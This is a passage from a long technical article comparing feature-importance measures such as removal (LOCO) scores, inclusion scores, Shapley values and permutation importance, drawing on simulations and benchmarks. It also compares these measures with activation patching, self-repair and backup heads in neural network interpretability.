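| Normalised LOCO | Undefined (0/0) | 1 and 1 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | The data do not determine it | 1 and 1 |
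| DFI | 0.5 and 0.5 by default, 1 and 1 with another transformation | Latent scores near 1 and 1, final scores depend on ε |
| DIP, for each feature | Inclusion 1, interaction 0, dependence −1 | Inclusion 0, interaction 1, dependence 0 |
| MCI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| UMFI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 if the transformation leaves the other switch unchanged |

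## What do experiments show about the size of the differences?

The population formulas assume the best possible model for every set of features. Analysts have imperfect models and limited data, so their estimates can be far from the population scores. Simulations can measure these errors because the researcher chooses the equation that generates the data and can calculate the population scores from it.

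### A simulation with known scores

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 scenarios, with 50 data sets for each. The scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four kinds of target. The linear target was a sum of features, and the threshold target counted each feature only when it was positive. The curved target summed functions such as squares and sines, and the interaction target consisted only of products of two terms.

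The experiments compared six learners. Two were tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the training rows as context and predict without further training. Three were boosted-tree programs, which build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The sixth was the elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients.

In every scenario, 60% of the features were irrelevant. Some of the relevant features had a proxy, and others came in redundant pairs, with the target depending on each pair's average. For a linear target and a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give the following population scores.

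| Feature | Inclusion score | Removal score | Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Feature with a proxy | 1 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |

For a member of a redundant pair, the inclusion score is 19 times the removal score.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether each estimator ranked the features with positive population scores at the top. If there were k such features, they selected the k features with the highest estimates and calculated the F1 score, which here is the proportion of the positive-score features that they selected. The table gives the range of average F1 scores across the five learners other than the elastic net.

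| Target | Single-feature refits | LOCO | SAGE (10 features only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.88–0.99 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Threshold | 0.87–0.99 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Curved | 0.77–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Interaction | Undefined | 0.79–0.83 | 0.89–0.96 |

Each estimator has its own target, so comparing the columns does not show which estimator is best. The target for LOCO is the set of features that enter the equation, while the targets for single-feature refits and SAGE also include correlated proxies. SAGE's task was also easier because it was run only with 10 features and used their true conditional distribution.

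Single-feature refits also did well at finding the features in the equation, except when the target was an interaction. The design helped them in the linear scenarios because all coefficients were 1. This gave a member of a redundant pair an inclusion score of ((1 + r)/2)², which is always higher than the proxy's r². This advantage can disappear when the coefficients are unequal.

For an interaction target, every inclusion score is 0 in the population, as in the ZW example, so single-feature scores cannot be used to identify the relevant features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead divided the sum of the absolute estimated scores by the variance of Y. The correct result is 0, but the average was 0.07 for TabPFN-3, one of the foundation models, and 6.5 for XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree programs.

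Much of this error may come from the boosted trees' settings, such as the number of trees, which were tuned once on all the features and reused for every smaller model. Settings that suit 50 features can make a single-feature model overfit so badly that it predicts worse than a constant. Even with a linear target, XGBoost's single-feature refits assigned 60% of the total absolute importance to features whose true inclusion score is 0, compared with 3% for TabPFN-3.

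LOCO found fewer of the relevant features when the target was an interaction, probably because the models had trouble learning products of features. Avoidable error averaged 22% to 27% of the variance of Y for the foundation models and 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. With linear targets, it averaged about 2% for the foundation models and 9% to 12% for the boosted trees. The elastic net cannot represent products, and its average F1 score for LOCO was 0.365, compared with about 0.35 for choosing features at random.

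High correlation made the relevant features even harder to find. In a test with an interaction target, 1,000 training rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, LOCO found 67% of the relevant features with TabPFN-3, 57% with the other foundation model and an average of 75% with the boosted trees.

The simulation covered only normally distributed features that are correlated in pairs. It also gave each estimator the number of features to select, which an analyst would not know. To save computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen left out most of the irrelevant features when they ran LOCO in the scenarios with 200 rows and 50 features, which made LOCO's task easier.

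### A feature that seems to disappear

A smaller simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows how a removal score can be real but too small to notice on a chart. They generated 10,000 rows with five features. X₁, X₃ and X₅ were independent standard normal variables, X₂ was almost identical to X₁, and X₄ was X₃ plus a little noise. The target was

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise

Ewald and colleagues write that only X₅ is associated with the target once all the other features are known. But their equations imply that X₄ is too, because X₄ differs from X₃ by noise that can't be inferred from X₃, and the target depends on that noise.

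The size of the effect depends on whether the 0.1 in the paper's description of the noise in Y is a standard deviation or a variance. It must be a standard deviation. If the variance were 0.1, no model could have an expected error below 0.1, but the paper's linear model, which included products of features, had a test error of 0.0103.

On that reading, a model without X₄ can use X₃ instead, so it misses only the noise in X₄ multiplied by (1 + X₅). This term has a variance of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A model without X₅ has no substitute and misses X₅(1 + X₄), which has a variance of 2.01. The other scores in the table follow from the same equations.

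| Feature | Inclusion score | Removal score | Shuffling score for the ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4.04 |
| X₅ | 1.00 | 2.01 | 4.02 |

X₄ and X₅ play the same role in the equation for Y and have nearly equal inclusion and shuffling scores, but the removal score of X₅ is a hundred times that of X₄. Ewald and colleagues plotted each score relative to the highest one, so the correct LOCO bar for X₄ would be 1% as long as the bar for X₅.

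A score of 0.02 still matters to anyone who needs accurate predictions, because it means the expected error triples from 0.01 to 0.03. The increase is also easy to detect. With two ideal models, the standard error of the LOCO estimate on the 3,000 test rows would be about 0.001, which would put the score roughly 19 standard errors above 0. An analyst should therefore compare a removal score with the model's remaining error and the score's standard error, as well as with the highest score on the chart.

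The single-feature models and the conditional version of predictive power correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as informative on their own. The version based on marginal sampling gave X₁ and X₂ negative scores in the linear model, because the two halves of the model's term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ no longer cancel when only one of these features is known. The remaining half is unrelated to Y, so it raises the expected error by 0.36², or about 0.13.

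### Summed scores and retrained models

Researchers can't calculate the correct scores for real data, so they need an indirect test. In 2020, Covert and colleagues retrained a model on each of many random sets of features and correlated its performance with the sum of the scores in that set. They used 1,500 sets of pixels for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and 5,000 sets of features for each of the other four data sets.

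| Data | Features | Test rows | LOCO | Single-feature models | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 4,521 | 0.9779 | 0.9666 | 0.9918 | 0.9937 |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 1,088 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 | 0.9798 | 0.9815 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 100 | 0.2621 | 0.9542 | 0.9571 | 0.9565 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 111 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 | 0.8581 | 0.8611 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10,000 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 | 0.4855 | 0.4868 |

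SAGE had the highest correlation on three data sets, but its lead was small. On MNIST it beat the single-feature models by 0.0003. Single-feature models led on the breast cancer data, and permutation importance led on credit quality. Covert and colleagues used marginal sampling in these experiments, so the results do not show how the ideal version of SAGE would have performed.

The high correlations are partly due to the design of the test. The random sets varied widely in size, and larger sets usually produce more accurate models. Even if a method gave every feature the same positive score, the sum of a set's scores would still correlate with accuracy, because it would be proportional to the number of features in the set. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of how well a method ranks the features.

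This may also explain why LOCO's correlation on MNIST was negative. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and Covert and colleagues note that removing one had a negligible effect on the retrained models, so the scores were mostly noise. However, all 784 scores were calculated by subtracting the loss of the same full model. If training produced a slightly worse full model than usual, every score would be slightly too low. The sum of the scores in a set of pixels would then fall as the set grew, while accuracy rose.

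Covert and colleagues also retrained models on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked MNIST pixels. SAGE was best at finding pixels that gave high accuracy, while single-feature models were best at finding those that gave low accuracy. Pixels near the edge of the image are nearly always blank, so single-feature models give them scores close to 0. LOCO gives scores close to 0 both to these pixels and to informative pixels in the middle that their neighbours can replace, so it can't distinguish the two.

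### Why small removal scores disappear in the noise

A LOCO estimate differs from the removal score for two reasons. The fitted models are worse than the best possible ones, and the analyst measures their losses on a limited number of test rows. The excess risk of a model is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible model. In these terms,

LOCO estimate = removal score + (excess risk of the smaller model − excess risk of the full model) + test-sample error

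In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's linear scenario with 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, each member of a redundant pair has a removal score of only 0.0475. The design sets the target's noise variance at 2.44, a quarter of the signal variance. Even if both models were perfect, the standard error of the feature's LOCO estimate on 2,000 test rows would therefore be about 0.015. With 10 features, the removal score is the same but the standard error is only 0.007, because the target contains less signal and therefore less noise.

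Training adds a larger error. An ordinary linear regression with 50 features and 200 training rows has an average excess risk of about 0.82, 17 times the removal score. The regression without the feature makes nearly the same errors, so most of the excess risk cancels when one model's risk is subtracted from the other's. The average LOCO estimate is 0.041, close to the correct value.

Less of the error cancels if training involves random choices, as it does for neural networks and many tree-based models. Suppose these choices make a model's loss vary with a standard deviation of only 1%, or about 0.033. LOCO trains a separate smaller model for each of the 30 irrelevant features, and each model has its own random error. The highest-scoring irrelevant feature would typically score about 0.07 above the average for irrelevant features, which is more than the 0.0475 that separates a relevant feature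 from an irrelevant one. An analyst who ranked the features by LOCO would often put an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

Having many features makes this worse. There are more irrelevant features that might score highly by chance, and each relevant feature is likely to have more substitutes, which lower its removal score. But the size of a typical training error depends on the loss of the whole model and does not shrink with the scores.

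### What ensembles can correct

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using several models to estimate importance. An analyst can calculate scores for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions to form an ensemble and calculate scores once.

The results differ because a loss function is not linear. For example, suppose the best prediction for a case is 10, and two models predict 9 and 11. Each has a squared error of 1, so their average error is 1. Their average prediction is 10, which has an error of 0. Under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the excess risk of an ensemble is at most the average excess risk of its members. Averaging the scores makes them less variable but leaves the average excess risk unchanged.

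Paillard and colleagues divide excess risk into three parts. Approximation error arises when a type of model can't represent the true relationship, estimation error arises from limited training data, and optimisation error arises from random choices during training. Training an ensemble's members on different samples of rows reduces estimation error, and training them from different random starting points reduces optimisation error. An ensemble of similar models reduces approximation error much less. For example, a hundred linear regressions together can't represent the staircase lamp.

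Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reduced TabPFN-3's ensemble from eight members to four to save computation. In the two scenarios they tested, this made a negligible difference to how well the importance estimates matched the true scores. This fits a simple calculation in which most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from the first few models. Suppose a model has an excess risk of 0.5, of which 0.1 is common to all models of its type and 0.4 comes from independent random errors. An ensemble of n such models has an excess risk of 0.1 + 0.4/n, which is 0.2 for four models, 0.15 for eight, and 0.14 for ten.

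The gain from scoring an ensemble is harder to predict for LOCO, because LOCO subtracts one excess risk from another. If the full and smaller models have the same average excess risk, averaging the LOCO scores over many training runs also removes the error. Scoring an ensemble has a clearer advantage when their average excess risks differ, for instance because the full model has to learn a difficult interaction that the smaller model cannot use.

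Paillard and colleagues argue that excess risk is the main source of error for flexible models. Earlier theory for confidence intervals around LOCO scores assumed that excess risk shrinks quickly enough to ignore as the sample grows. They consider this unrealistic for large neural networks and random forests, whose errors can shrink very slowly when there are many features. They report that experiments on standard benchmarks and UK Biobank protein measurements support scoring the ensemble.

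Ensembles correct only estimation errors, so even a perfect one would still give both of the identical blood tests a LOCO score of 0.

### Choosing features in real tables

In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared how well 14 methods, including importance scores, and a random baseline select features from 71 real data sets. Each method chose a fixed number of features, and the researchers then trained five kinds of predictive model on those features. The methods included LOCO and two single-feature measures, the F-test and mutual information. The F-test measures how strongly the target is associated with one feature at a time.

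Both single-feature measures ranked among the four best methods by average improvement over random selection, alongside two methods based on decision trees. The F-test was also one of the fastest. LOCO performed poorly and was among the slowest.

Schäfer and colleagues limited each selection to one hour, and when a method ran out of time, they filled the remaining places with randomly chosen features. LOCO's low rank may therefore reflect its slowness as well as redundant features and noisy refits, and the main results do not separate these causes.

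The time limit still matters to anyone who wants to protect redundant features by recalculating LOCO after every deletion, as Molnar suggests. Cutting 100 features to 50 this way takes about 3,800 refits, compared with 100 for a single round of LOCO. Backward elimination, a related method in the benchmark that discards features step by step, ran out of time in up to 47% of runs.

Schäfer and colleagues also measured stability by repeating the selection on 25 random resamples of the rows, and validity by adding columns of random noise and counting how many of the selected features were original. The F-test ranked highest on both. But the noise columns were independent of everything else, so they are easy to reject with a single-feature score. A proxy that adds no information beyond the other features would still count as a correct choice, because it belongs to the original data.

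A method can score poorly on the validity test because it handles redundancy well. One method scored below random selection, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest this may be because it tends to discard redundant features. Every method had to return a fixed number of features, so a method that rejected a duplicate had to select another feature in its place, possibly a noise column.

The success of single-feature measures suggests that purely joint effects are not a major obstacle in most of these data sets, as in the yeast experiments. This success is weaker evidence about any particular data set, because an average over all 71 can hide a few in which the most useful features work only in combination.

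## Does the same problem arise with the internal parts of neural networks?

Researchers also give importance scores to the internal parts of neural networks. A language model, for example, has many layers, each with several attention heads and a block of neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current position, and a neuron computes one number from the numbers it receives. These parts add their outputs to a running total, and the model predicts the next word from the final total. To find out which parts an ability depends on, researchers disable a part in a run that succeeds or restore it in one that fails.

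### Disabling and restoring

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains both procedures with pairs of prompts. For example, the clean input is "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted input is "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris".

To disable a head, a researcher runs the model on the clean input but replaces the head's output with its output on the corrupted input. The score is the fall in the probability of "Rome" relative to "Paris". To restore a head, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input but inserts the head's output from the clean input. The score is the rise in the same relative probability. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising. Averaging over many pairs of prompts gives a global score. A simpler way to disable a part, which needs no second prompt,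 is to set its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation).

### When either part is enough and when both are necessary

Suppose heads A and B both feed a later part of the network, which produces the right answer (1) or the wrong one (0). Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Score for disabling A or B | Score for restoring A or B |
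|---|---|---|
| OR: either head is enough | 0 | 1 |
| AND: both heads are necessary | 1 | 0 |

In the OR arrangement, disabling A doesn't change the output because B still works, and restoring A alone repairs the output. In the AND arrangement, disabling A breaks the output, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it because B's output is still corrupted.

Disabling corresponds to the removal score, because it takes one part away when all the others have their clean outputs. Restoring corresponds to the inclusion score, because it supplies one clean output when all the others are corrupted. Heads in an OR arrangement therefore score like exact copies of a feature, and heads in an AND arrangement score like the exclusive-or switches. (As input features, two bits joined by AND had inclusion scores above 0, but those scores averaged over all four combinations of the bits. Here the researcher compares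 only two states of the network.)

The arrangement depends on the prompts as well as the network. Suppose heads A and B are both active on the clean input and inactive on the corrupted one, and the later part responds only when both are active. If the researcher swaps the two inputs, both heads are inactive in the clean run, and activating just one doesn't change the output. Disabling either head now scores 0 and restoring either scores 1, so the same circuit behaves like an OR.

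### Where the analogy stops

The researcher does not retrain the network after disabling a part. If a later layer averages the outputs of two identical heads, disabling one halves the signal, whereas a retrained network could rely entirely on the other head. In this respect, disabling a head is more like permutation importance than LOCO.

Parts of a network also depend on one another in a way that input features do not. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted input changes only the word "Nobel", disabling either the head or the neuron breaks the output, and restoring either one repairs it. The head and the neuron therefore each score 1 for removal and 1 for inclusion, for a total of 4. For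 two features with a joint power of 1, the four scores would sum to 2. The total is higher here because the neuron recalculates its output whenever the head's output changes, so changing the head also changes the neuron.

If the corrupted input replaces both words, restoring the head no longer works, because the neuron also requires "Peace". The choice of corrupted input can thus change a part's score from 1 to 0. It can also prevent both procedures from detecting a part. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Any part that only detects that the answer is a country has the same output on both prompts, so exchanging the outputs has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested restoring in models with up to 6 billion parameters, likewise found that the corruption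 method and performance measure could change the results.

### Later layers that compensate

Early experiments on language models found that disabling a part of the network often weakens the answer by less than the part directly contributes to it, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the answer's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. For each layer, they compared how much its output added directly to the logit with how much the logit fell when they disabled the layer. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution.

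Disabling one layer of attention heads lowered the logit of the preferred answer by less than the layer had directly added, for two reasons. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some later blocks of neurons that normally lowered the logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there directly added 1 to the logit, disabling it would therefore make it appear to add only about 0.3. Researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, but this model had never used dropout.

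Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with individual heads and ordinary text, including 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that remains when they disable the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and disabling a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

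Some of this compensation occurs simply because the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before making a prediction. Disabling a head whose output reinforces the rest of the network's makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. As a rough estimate, Rushing and Nanda find that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers.

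Heimersheim and Nanda think researchers can usually still detect an important part, because a remaining effect of 30% is fairly large. That is reasonable for deciding whether a part matters at all, but less reassuring for ranking parts, because some heads are compensated for more than others.

### Backups and opposition

Disabling a part can produce a low score even when no other part can do the same job, because a later part may cancel most of its effect. Suppose that part P adds 1 to the logit, a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, and no other part has the same information as P. Disabling P also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is P's true net contribution. Restoring P in a corrupted run also restores the subtraction, so the logit rises by the same 0.3.

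Suppose instead that P has a backup, which is inactive while P works but adds 0.7 when P fails. Disabling P still causes a loss of 0.3, but restoring P produces a gain of 1. Comparing the two scores therefore reveals a difference that the disabling score alone would not.

Both procedures can miss the backup. Disabling it has no effect while P works, and restoring its clean-run output has no effect either, because the backup was inactive in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR arrangements, but in a simple OR, restoring either part would repair the output.

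Researchers have found evidence of both mechanisms. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model, and tests this in GPT-2 small and four instruction-tuned models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

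Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often shifted to supply some of it, although they caution that this may be a separate mechanism. GPT-2 did not show the reversal. Since much of the research on backup heads used GPT-2 small, its results may not carry over to other models.

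*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding backup heads by disabling the known main heads, then measuring how much more damage the loss of each remaining head causes than it did in the intact model. The main test used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The method ranked a known backup head above a head that was not a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance. Molnar's procedure applies the same remedy by recalculating removal scores after each deletion.

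### Using both procedures to classify connections

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines disabling and restoring to identify which connections between parts a task depends on. It labels a connection AND if only disabling detects it, and OR if only restoring detects it. It labels a connection ADDER if both methods detect it, meaning its effect simply adds to the effects of the others.

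They tested these labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections to the same part. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing a single OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The AND connections usually joined parts with different functions, while the OR connections came almost entirely from parts with the same function. This fits the idea that AND connections combine different pieces of information and OR connections serve as backups.

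Chen and colleagues then applied three existing search methods to three language tasks. Searches that used both procedures found sets of connections whose removal did more damage than removing equally large sets found by disabling alone. The results also varied less between repeated searches. When a search deletes connections one at a time, it keeps whichever OR connection it tests last, because the earlier deletions have made it essential, so the result depends on the order of testing.

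However, the combined search did not clearly improve how well the selected connections reproduced the model's behaviour on their own. Reproducing the behaviour requires only one spare, so finding the others doesn't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

The labels also depend on how many connections each procedure selects. If disabling selects many more than restoring, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled AND, so Chen and colleagues make the two selections equal in size. Even then, a connection that belongs to one AND and one OR arrangement could appear in both selections and be labeled ADDER. The same ambiguity arises when redundant and complementary information cancel in the difference between a feature's two scores.

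Restoring only one of several disabled parts can achieve little. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of attention heads chosen because disabling them together produced a target type of language impairment. With a set disabled, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly. Restoring the most helpful single head among those tested raised the median to 5.5, while restoring the whole set raised it to 8, close to the intact models' 8.5. But the search added a second head only when no single head was enough, which favoured joint effects. Heads with small separate effects could also produce this pattern, so the results do not prove that the heads formed an AND arrangement.

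### Shapley scores for neurons

Shapley averaging can also be applied to internal parts. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used it to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image-classification network. Each filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. To measure the accuracy of a subset of filters, they replaced the output of each filter outside the subset with its average output, without retraining the network.

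Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley scores lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered for particular kinds of image, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley scores reduced accuracy on those images more than removing the filters that had lowered accuracy most when disabled one at a time.

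Averaging treats redundant and complementary parts of a network less evenly than it treats redundant and complementary input features. Most small subsets of filters cannot classify images, so adding one more filter to them gains nothing. Ghorbani and Zou skipped these cases, which made the calculation almost ten times faster.

Suppose that filters are added in random order to a network that works only when at least 90% of them are active. If two filters are interchangeable, each gets credit only when it joins in the last tenth of the order and its partner joins later, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. If both are necessary, each gets credit when it joins in the last tenth and its partner is already present, which happens in about 9.5% of orders. The necessary filters therefore score 19 times as high as the interchangeable ones. If the network contained only those two filters and had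 no 90% requirement, each would score one half in either case.

Ghorbani and Zou also trained a smaller network with and without dropout. The Shapley scores were closer to zero in the dropout version, and removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, had little effect on its performance. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that dropout encourages redundancy, which would explain both results. Even so, removing the thirty highest-scoring filters destroyed the network's performance.

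Two methods apply Shapley averaging to fewer parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides credit among the three channels of an attention head, which determine where the head looks and what it copies. An exact calculation is easy because there are only eight combinations of clean and corrupted channels. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) scores whole layers to decide how much to compress each one. *Circuit Fingerprints* gives excluded channels corrupted inputs, and *All for 1-Bit* reduces the size of excluded layers. Because neither method switches parts off completely, small subsets are less likely to leave a network that does nothing.

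## Which measure answers which question?

When removal and inclusion scores rank a feature differently, researchers disagree about whether one ranking is wrong or each is correct for a different question.

### Is a low score a biased score?

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the quantity it should estimate. The literature on feature importance uses the word more loosely. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), a survey, lists five studies that stress how correlated features harm permutation importance, and calls this effect a bias. But a removal score can be low even in the whole population, where there is no sampling error, so whether it is biased depends on what it should measure.

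Verdinelli and Wasserman propose as an axiom that a feature's score should not depend on its correlation with the other features. If two features each have a coefficient of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, raising one by a unit while holding the other fixed raises the target by a unit, just as it would if they were uncorrelated. Each feature's removal score is 0.02, which is badly wrong by this standard.

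Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe such results as "differences between targets, not necessarily failures of recovery". Ewald and colleagues similarly hold that no single score can reveal more than one type of association. On this view, 0.02 correctly measures how much accuracy the model would lose without the feature, and the mistake is to read it as the feature's whole effect. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote a paper by Hama, Mase and Owen which says that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", a remark that fits this view better than Verdinelli and Wasserman's own.

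The two views disagree only about the size of the removal score, so they are closer than the word "bias" suggests. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call a feature structurally important if no function of the other features can reproduce the best prediction. Under squared error, this is true exactly when the removal score is above zero. In the linear example, the score is above zero unless the features are perfectly correlated, so it correctly shows that the prediction depends on the feature.

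Verdinelli and Wasserman are right to worry about readers. When Krishna and colleagues (cited by Ewald and colleagues) asked practitioners to choose between explanation methods, most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition. Someone who picks LOCO this way could easily misread it. But replacing the removal score with a squared coefficient would mislead readers who want to know how much worse the predictions would be without the feature. It seems better to state beside the score which question it answers, and to keep the word "bias" for estimates that are off from the quantity they are meant to measure, such as the random forest estimates of LOCO that were too low for correlated features.

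### Three questions about association

Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers, such as the levels of certain proteins in the blood, and wants to relate them to a disease. The doctor could ask three questions about each biomarker:

1. Is it associated with the disease at all?
2. Is it associated with the disease given all the other biomarkers, so that the best possible prediction requires it?
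3. Is it associated with the disease given a chosen set G of biomarkers, or can G replace it?

The answers can differ for the same feature. A staircase switch by itself has no association with the lamp, but it has a strong one given the position of the other switch. For a duplicated blood test, the answer is yes to question 1 and no to question 2. The answer to question 3 can change with G.

The table lists measures for each question and the conditions under which a positive population score proves the association. These conditions apply to squared error and cross-entropy.

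| Question | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| At all | Inclusion score (LOCI) | The single-feature model is the best possible |
| At all | Permutation importance | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same target value |
| Given all others | Removal score (LOCO) | The full and reduced models are the best possible |
| Given all others | Conditional permutation importance | None on the model, but resampling must preserve the feature's dependence on the others |
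| Given G | Gain from adding the feature to a model that uses only G | Both models are the best possible |
| Given G | Relative feature importance | The feature is independent of those outside G among cases with the same target value and the same values of G |

For question 1, Ewald and colleagues point out that a direct test of association between two variables is often simpler than an importance score. The condition for permutation importance is also hard to meet. Medical tests with unrelated errors may satisfy it, but two readings from the same device probably won't.

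These results concern population scores, and an estimated score can be above zero by chance. Ewald and colleagues apply the results to a random forest trained on 731 days of bicycle rentals and conclude that the features with the highest LOCO scores, including temperature and season, are associated with rentals given all the other features. That is plausible, but the ranking does not prove it without a significance test.

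A score of zero is harder to interpret, because a feature can score zero even when the outcome depends on it. Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients. At one, every patient stays five days. At the other, half stay one day and half stay nine. The mean is five days at both, so knowing the hospital does not improve the prediction under squared error. The hospital therefore scores 0, even though the distribution of stays differs between the two.

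Cross-entropy detects this dependence. If the three lengths of stay are treated as classes, their uncertainty is 1.5 bits, and knowing the hospital removes 1 bit of it. Ewald and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, an inclusion score of zero proves that the feature and target are independent, and a removal score of zero proves that they are independent given the other features, provided the models output the true probabilities. This holds because mutual information is zero only when variables are independent. With either loss, a zero from a poorly fitted model may only mean that the model failed to learn the relationship.

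### Dropping or replacing a measurement

If a hospital wants to stop a costly test and keep everything else, it needs the test's removal score. If it used the inclusion score, it might keep paying for information it already has. Similarly, a college that judged letters of recommendation by their inclusion score would keep collecting them, although they add almost no information beyond school grades and SAT scores.

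The hospital must also judge whether the true removal score is small. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that the usual confidence interval for LOCO fails near zero because the estimate is no longer approximately normally distributed there. They widen the interval on each side by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the target and n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows and a standard deviation of 1, this adds 0.03 to each side, which would make a feature that explains 2% of the variance hard to distinguish from a useless one. They admit that this and the other known solutions are ad hoc. For the hospital's decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the interval contains zero. The hospital can drop the test if the upper end is below the largest loss it would accept.

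Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the same measure for decisions about acquiring new data, because a new measurement is worth only what it adds to the existing ones.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the inclusion score for choosing a cheap stand-in to replace an expensive test, if the model will use the stand-in alone. The stand-in's removal score is 0 as long as the expensive test remains in the data, so an analyst who relied on that score would reject a good substitute.

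If the model will keep other features, the analyst should instead calculate the stand-in's gain with those features present and the expensive one absent. This can change the answer. In the product example, a stand-in for Z is useless alone but valuable to a model that already has W.

### Selecting features step by step

Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain. Its first step uses inclusion scores, and each later step uses the gain given the features already chosen. It handles exact copies well because once one of two identical blood tests is in the model, the other adds nothing.

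Forward selection cannot identify a useful first feature under exclusive-or, because neither input improves the predictions alone. Suppose the data contain the two staircase switches and 18 useless features. At the first step, all 20 gains are 0 bits. If the analyst's rule is to stop when no feature improves the predictions, the procedure ends with an empty model, although the two switches together determine the state of the lamp. If the analyst makes the procedure continue, it has to choose features at random until one switch enters. The other switch's gain then rises from 0 to 1 bit, so that switch enters next. On average, six useless features enter before the first switch does.

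Molnar's backward elimination procedure deletes the feature with the lowest removal score and then recalculates the scores of the rest. It keeps both switches because each starts with a removal score of 1 bit. It also handles exact copies if it deletes only one feature at a time. Suppose the data contain the two identical blood tests, with a joint power of 3, and the patient's age, which adds an independent 0.5. Each test starts with a removal score of 0 because the other provides the same information. After the procedure deletes one test, the other's score rises to 3.

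| Features in the model | Score of test A | Score of test B | Score of age | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests and age | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Test B and age | – | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Age only | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the analyst's rule is to delete features that score below 0.1. Deleting test A raises the score of test B to 3, so eliminating one feature at a time stops at the second row. Deleting all the low-scoring features at once leads to the third row and loses 3 of the 3.5 units, because each test's score of 0 was computed with the other test present.

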